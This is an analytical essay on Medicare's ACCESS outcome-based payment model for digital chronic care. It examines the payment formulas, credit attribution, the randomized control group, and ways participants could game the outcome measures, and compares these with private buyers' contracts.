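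## Performance payments for digital health care, including Medicare's ACCESS model

Medicare has begun to pay for digital health care based on recorded outcomes, much as British government departments do with rate cards. Its ACCESS model, which started on July 5, 2026, also has a randomized control group, which rate cards lack. But under the published rules, evaluators use that group only to judge the program as a whole. Medicare pays each organization according to how many of its patients reach their targets, including those who would have reached them anyway.

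The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of Medicare, set out the design of ACCESS in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. ACCESS is a voluntary ten-year test for people with Original Medicare, the version that the government runs directly. The care can be anything from video appointments to exercise therapy in which an AI system guides the patient and a physical therapist supervises. Medicare normally pays for each visit or service. This suits software badly and could become very expensive, because software can deliver more activity at almost no extra cost. ACCESS instead pays a fixed amount per patient and lets the organizations that join, called participants, decide how to deliver the care under a physician's oversight.

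### How the payment works

Patients enroll in one or more of four tracks. CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the yearly prices and targets through the end of 2027:

| Track | First year | Later years | Example of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure and other early heart and metabolic problems | $360 | $180 | Systolic blood pressure down by 15 mmHg, or below 130 |
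| Diabetes, kidney disease and artery disease | $420 | $210 | HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, down by 1 percentage point or below 7.5% |
| Chronic muscle and joint pain | $180 | None | For back pain, a disability score down by 8 points out of 100 |
| Depression and anxiety | $180 | $90 | For a patient who starts at 10 or more on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, a fall of 5 points |

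A patient counts as a success only if they meet every required target in the track. Medicare pays 80% of the price and the patient owes the other 20%, which participants can waive if they do so for everyone. Medicare pays up to half of its share in monthly installments and withholds the rest until the year ends. If at least 50% of a participant's patients succeed, it receives the full amount. If 40% do, it receives 40/50, or 80%. The cut can't exceed half, but Medicare may expel participants that do very badly.

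The payment document, out by late February 2026 (Hethcoat, 2026, *CMS ACCESS Model Update*), replaced several earlier rules. The request for applications had given a 10 mmHg fall in blood pressure as an example target and had promised quarterly payments. It had also required final measurements at the end of the year, even from patients who reached their targets sooner, to check that the improvement lasted. Participants can now report success up to 90 days early, or up to 180 days early for pain, depression and anxiety, and the success still counts if the patient later gets worse. A participant can therefore get full credit for a patient whose depression lifts after six months and returns by month twelve.

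### What a participant with no effect earns

Suppose a participant treats 100 patients for depression and anxiety in their first year. Medicare's share of the price is $144 per patient, so the full payment is $14,400. The last column is something Medicare wouldn't know:

| Would succeed without the participant | Succeed with it | Medicare pays | Successes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | $11,520 | 0 |
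| 40 | 50 | $14,400 | 10 |
| 40 | 80 | $14,400 | 40 |
| 5 | 25 | $7,200 | 20 |

The participant in the top row achieves nothing and earns 80% of the maximum, while the one in the bottom row helps 20 people with stubborn problems and earns considerably less. Between 25 and 50 successes, the formula pays $288 for each one. Outside that range, another success brings no more money, so the formula gives a participant that already expects to reach 50 no financial reason to improve care further.

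Nobody has published the share of patients who would meet the targets without ACCESS. For depression, it could be large. If patients' scores fell by 3 points on average over the year without the program, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 5 points, about a third of patients would improve by at least 5 points. The track also requires patients to meet an anxiety target, and fewer would meet both, though patients who start with mild anxiety only have to keep it mild.

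CMS points out that setting a target relative to each patient's starting point gives participants less reason to avoid the sickest people. A patient who starts with a systolic pressure of 160 needs to reach 145, not 130. But this baseline can be unfair to a participant whose patients have an illness that usually gets worse, since keeping them stable may be a considerable achievement. Medicare set no improvement target for kidney function, partly because kidney disease progresses so differently from one patient to another. Participants only have to report the starting test results.

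The lower payments for later years partly reward stability. A patient whose blood pressure is already under control only has to keep it there. Some of these patients would have stayed stable without support, but the payment is the same for them as for those who would have relapsed.

### Several providers, one patient

In the request for applications, CMS says that some health plans and groups of doctors struggle to contract with digital health companies partly because it is hard to tell which savings came from which company, especially when a patient uses several. ACCESS deals with this mostly through rules about who can bill.

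A patient can be enrolled with only one participating company per track at a time, so two companies can't both claim the same fall in blood pressure under the program. A patient can switch companies after 90 days, which starts a new care period. The old company can't drop the patient from its success rate, even if the patient had been improving steadily. Participating companies and their affiliates also can't bill Medicare in the usual way for patients in their care.

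Patients can use different participants for different tracks, and Medicare pays each participant its full price. If one company relieves a patient's back pain and the patient becomes less depressed as a result, a second company treating the patient for depression can count that improvement as its own success. Medicare takes 5% off the cheaper track when the same participant provides both, but this discount reflects lower administrative costs, not shared credit. A participant can also count an improvement as a success when it comes from the patient's own doctor prescribing a better blood pressure drug.

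The substitute spend adjustment is the rule that comes closest to accounting for outside help. Medicare lists services that it considers substitutes for each track, such as a new physical therapy evaluation for someone in the pain track. If more than 10% of a participant's patients get a listed service from another Medicare provider for the same condition, Medicare reduces the participant's payment. For example, if 80% of patients get no substitute services, the participant receives 80/90, or 89%, of the full amount. This deduction can't exceed 25%, and if a participant also faces a deduction for poor outcomes, Medicare applies only the larger one.

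In the example with 100 depression patients, a participant with at least 50 successes would lose $160 for each patient beyond the tenth who got a listed service. That is more than the $144 Medicare pays for treating the patient. A participant with only 40 successes would already have lost 20%, so up to 28 of its patients could get a listed service without the participant losing more.

The deduction doesn't really divide credit, because it is the same whether the outside physical therapist cured the patient or did nothing, and the therapist gets the usual Medicare fee either way. It makes more sense as a charge for duplicate spending, since an app meant to replace some ordinary care saves less money if patients also get that care.

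Participants could also discourage patients from seeking outside help. They can see their patients' Medicare claims, and they talk to those patients far more often than most doctors do. A few reassuring messages might be enough to put off an appointment. Medicare limits this danger by counting only newly started outside care, tolerating it for a tenth of patients, and requiring participants to refer people whose needs they can't meet. For depression and anxiety, the original list of services that count included individual psychotherapy. The CMS payment document replaces it with psychiatric evaluations and the start of psychiatric care coordinated by a primary care practice. This is an improvement, although a new therapist may bill the first appointment as an evaluation, which would still count.

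Medicare pays other clinicians separately for working with a participant. A primary care doctor can bill about $30 for reviewing a participant's update and recording any action taken, up to about $100 a year per track, plus about $10 for helping the patient get started. The fee doesn't depend on the patient's results. For a depressed patient, these reviews could cost Medicare more than half as much as the treatment.

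Another overlap involves accountable care organizations, groups of doctors and hospitals that share in the savings when Medicare spends less than expected on their patients. According to CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions*, ACCESS payments should not affect the calculation of those savings in 2026 and 2027, but will count from 2028. Until then, if an ACCESS participant keeps a patient out of hospital, the patient's accountable care organization may earn a share of the savings with no deduction for the ACCESS payments. Medicare would then reward two organizations for the same avoided hospital stay. Including the payments from 2028 makes the total more accurate but doesn't determine which organization prevented the stay.

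### The randomized evaluation

When someone tries to enroll in a track, the participant uses a Medicare computer system to check whether the person is eligible and whether they are in the control group. In the first year, one applicant in ten is in the control group. These people can't join that track for 12 months, but they keep all their usual Medicare benefits. Evaluators will use Medicare claims, surveys and other data to compare the groups' costs, use of services and health.

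This is a sound way to test whether ACCESS is better than ordinary Medicare, because the comparison includes everyone who tries to join. The control group can still see doctors and use other apps, so the baseline is ordinary care.

The results could also greatly affect participants' income. According to CMS, the government may expand the program or make it permanent if it improves care without raising costs, or cuts costs without harming care. But the 160 organizations in the program would share that reward, so one that achieves nothing can benefit from the good work of the others. Each organization's own payment still depends only on its patients' recorded results.

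To pay for measured effects instead, Medicare would have to collect the same outcomes from the control group. Claims record that a patient saw a doctor but not the patient's PHQ-9 score, so Medicare would need to send control patients the questionnaires and blood pressure cuffs at the same times as the treatment group. It would also have to examine applicants before the lottery. At present, a participant learns the lottery result before confirming that the applicant has a qualifying condition, so the control group probably includes some people whom a participant would have turned away.

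Sample size is a harder problem. A participant with 1,000 applicants would have about 100 of them in its control group. If 50% of its patients succeeded and 40% of the control group did, the estimated effect would be 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 20. That is much too wide to set a single company's fee. Medicare could instead pool the control groups across all participants in a track, which would give a fairly precise estimate of the share of patients who succeed without the program. It could then subtract that share from every participant's success rate. The adjustment would need to reflect each participant's mix of patients, because otherwise companies would look for people who were about to recover anyway.

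Medicare would also have to change the price per success. In the earlier example, it pays $14,400 for 50 successes, 10 of which the participant caused. Paying the same total for only those 10 would mean $1,440 each. A participant that caused 40 would then earn $57,600, so Medicare would have to decide whether an extra success is worth $1,440. It could keep paying half the money monthly, as it does now, and use the control group only for the withheld half.

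A payment rule of this kind would also need a control group for as long as the contracts last. CMS says it may change the 10% share or eliminate the control group in later years, once the evaluation no longer needs it. That is reasonable for a one-time evaluation of the program.

### Openings for manipulation

A participant can benefit from regression to the mean without trying, and can benefit more by choosing when to measure.

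Suppose a patient's systolic pressure is usually 136. If the starting measurement is 151, returning to 136 counts as a 15-point improvement. With the 10-point target in the earlier example, a starting measurement of 146 would have been enough, so the stricter target gives some protection. Medicare also requires each submission to be the average of at least three readings from an approved arm cuff that transmits them automatically. Automatic transmission prevents invented numbers, and averaging smooths out brief fluctuations. Averaging won't help much if the patient is anxious or in pain that day, since all three readings may be high.

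ACCESS has a special rule for white-coat hypertension, the misleadingly high first readings that are common in clinics. A participant can start treating a patient who only reports having high blood pressure. If later home readings show that the patient doesn't have it, and the patient isn't taking medication for it and has no other qualifying condition, the patient leaves the program. A participant that submits those readings can keep up to two months of payments for the patient, while one that hides them must return all the payments. Participants with many such cases may face an audit.

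That is a well-designed incentive to admit a mistake, but it covers only people who don't have high blood pressure. Someone who has it, but whose first reading was unusually high, stays in the program with an inflated baseline. Averaging readings over several weeks before enrollment would be a better defense against this.

For depression and anxiety, a participant can also choose when to submit the final scores, at any time from day 185 to day 425. The published rules set no obvious limit on how often it can ask a patient the questions before submitting. If a patient has a 30% chance of meeting the targets on any one date, the chance of meeting them on at least one of three dates is 66%, assuming the scores are independent. A participant whose care has no effect would go from 60% of the full payment to all of it. Scores on nearby dates tend to be similar, so the real gain would be smaller.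 Requiring a single date for everyone would remove this gain.

Depression scores depend on patients' answers to a questionnaire, and the company that administers it has a payment that depends on the scores. The company can't change the wording, order or layout of the questionnaire or preselect an answer, and it has to keep records for audits. But its chatbot could still influence the answers by telling patients throughout the week before the survey how much progress they have made.

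A single point on the PHQ-9 can also affect payment at the start. A patient who scores 10 qualifies for the $180 first-year price. A patient who scores 9, and whose anxiety score is also below its cutoff, qualifies for at most $90, and only with a referral and a recorded history of depression. Both the participant and a patient who wants help therefore have a reason to prefer a score of 10.

ACCESS is stricter about patients who leave. Those who quit or stop responding count as failures, and Medicare excludes only people who move out of the area or become ineligible. A participating organization can't refuse a whole condition within a track, though it can propose narrower exclusions for Medicare to approve. It can still aim its advertising at people who are likely to recover. It also has 60 days to submit a new patient's starting measurements, and if it doesn't, the patient leaves the program.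 A company could use that time to see who answers its messages, then submit measurements only for those patients.

A participant normally gets the higher first-year price only if it hasn't treated the patient in that track within the past two years, but the higher price applies again if the patient moves to a different participant. Two organizations with the same owner could therefore try to profit by exchanging patients. Applicants must disclose their affiliates and any owner with a stake of at least 5%, so Medicare has the information it would need to detect this.

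### Expansion before results

On September 15, 2026, health officials held an event to promote ACCESS. *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) reports that by then Medicare had accepted 160 organizations, including virtual clinics, app developers and makers of wearable devices. Private insurers that cover 165 million Americans had pledged to adopt similar payment methods. By November, Medicare was mailing letters about ACCESS to the people it insures, according to *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS* (NCPA, 2026), a notice for pharmacists.

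*CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that the program will add tracks for heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), substance use disorders and quitting tobacco from spring 2027. It will also pay for a longer period of care for chronic pain. The new conditions pose different problems for a baseline that compares patients with their own past. Heart failure and COPD often get worse, so a target that required improvement could deny credit for useful care. Some smokers quit without help, so counting everyone who quits would give too much credit.

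Medicare announced the expansion before any patient had completed a 12-month care period, so it could not yet know whether ACCESS works. Expanding this early may be defensible for a test, since new tracks can have their own control groups. But the private insurers may copy only the payment rules. Medicare's materials for them include a sample contract, billing codes and software for calculating the deductions, but not a randomized comparison.

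Criticism so far has focused more on whether clinics can cope. Barr (2026), in *VBC Risk Is Outpacing Provider Readiness, CMS Must Act*, names ACCESS among several new Medicare models and argues that many clinicians and health systems lack what they need to measure and manage their results. Barr considers this a significant reason why earlier attempts to pay for value had mixed results. If Barr is right, ACCESS may favor software companies over ordinary clinics because the companies already collect data all day, whether or not they help patients more.

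### How private buyers set the terms

US employers and health plans have experimented with similar contracts for years. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates digital health products, interviewed more than 50 buyers, sellers and advisers for its playbook on these contracts, PHTI (2026). Many buyers pay a monthly fee and are entitled to reclaim part of it if the seller misses its targets. These "clawbacks" lead to disputes, and an executive at a national health plan said every one they had seen was contentious. Any money owed usually becomes a discount on future bills.

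The playbook recommends paying a smaller fee for patients who use the service and withholding the rest until someone has checked the results, which is close to what ACCESS does. It also recommends partial payment for partial success. For example, a contract might pay the full bonus for a 10% improvement in blood pressure control and part of it for 5% to 9%. This avoids a sharp cutoff like the one in Denver's jail payments.

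A contract that pays a monthly fee for each active user has to define who is active. One health plan's contract counts only people who use the app on at least 80% of days, while other sellers want credit for anyone who answers a single phone call. A strict definition saves the buyer money, but it would make the seller's results look better than they are if the contract also measured outcomes only among those people. ACCESS avoids this problem by counting patients who leave.

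For clinical results, PHTI focuses on measurement quality. It prefers laboratory tests to readings taken under poor conditions, and it wants a clinician or an independent firm, rather than the seller, to administer depression questionnaires. ACCESS is weaker on that point. PHTI's playbook also notes that sicker patients may regress more toward the mean, making a seller's targets easier to reach, but it doesn't generally require a comparison group as a condition of paying for clinical improvement.

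It is stricter about money, advising buyers to pay for claimed savings only when they can compare users with a statistically valid group of similar people, matched on propensity scores. An executive at the railroad company Amtrak said buyers are suspicious because sellers produce most of the savings estimates themselves, using assumptions that make them look good, and Amtrak cannot check the estimates. The Wonderful Company, another employer, requires matched comparisons based on insurance claims and the right to audit them. That is much better than accepting the seller's figures, but if the comparison group consists of employees who chose not to use the service, it can go wrong in the same way as the wellness comparison at the University of Illinois.

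In these contracts, "attribution" mostly means deciding which members count toward a seller's results, not dividing credit for an improvement among the seller, the member's doctor and everyone else who helped. Buyers can limit double payment by, for example, checking whether a new service duplicates one they already offer. AT&T has its own actuaries check sellers' savings claims against its insurance data, and it renews contracts based on a yearly score that also covers health results, access and members' experience. A buyer can use such a score to drop a poor service, but a good score could still reflect help from someone else.

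One regional health plan randomly assigns some members to receive a new service and others to a control group before it signs a larger contract. PHTI finds that employers are unlikely to run pilots, because they worry about excluding employees and have fewer staff to analyze the results. Most contracts also last only one to three years, which leaves little time to test a service first. A health plan could run the trial and share the results with the employers it serves, which would otherwise have to rely on the seller's claims.
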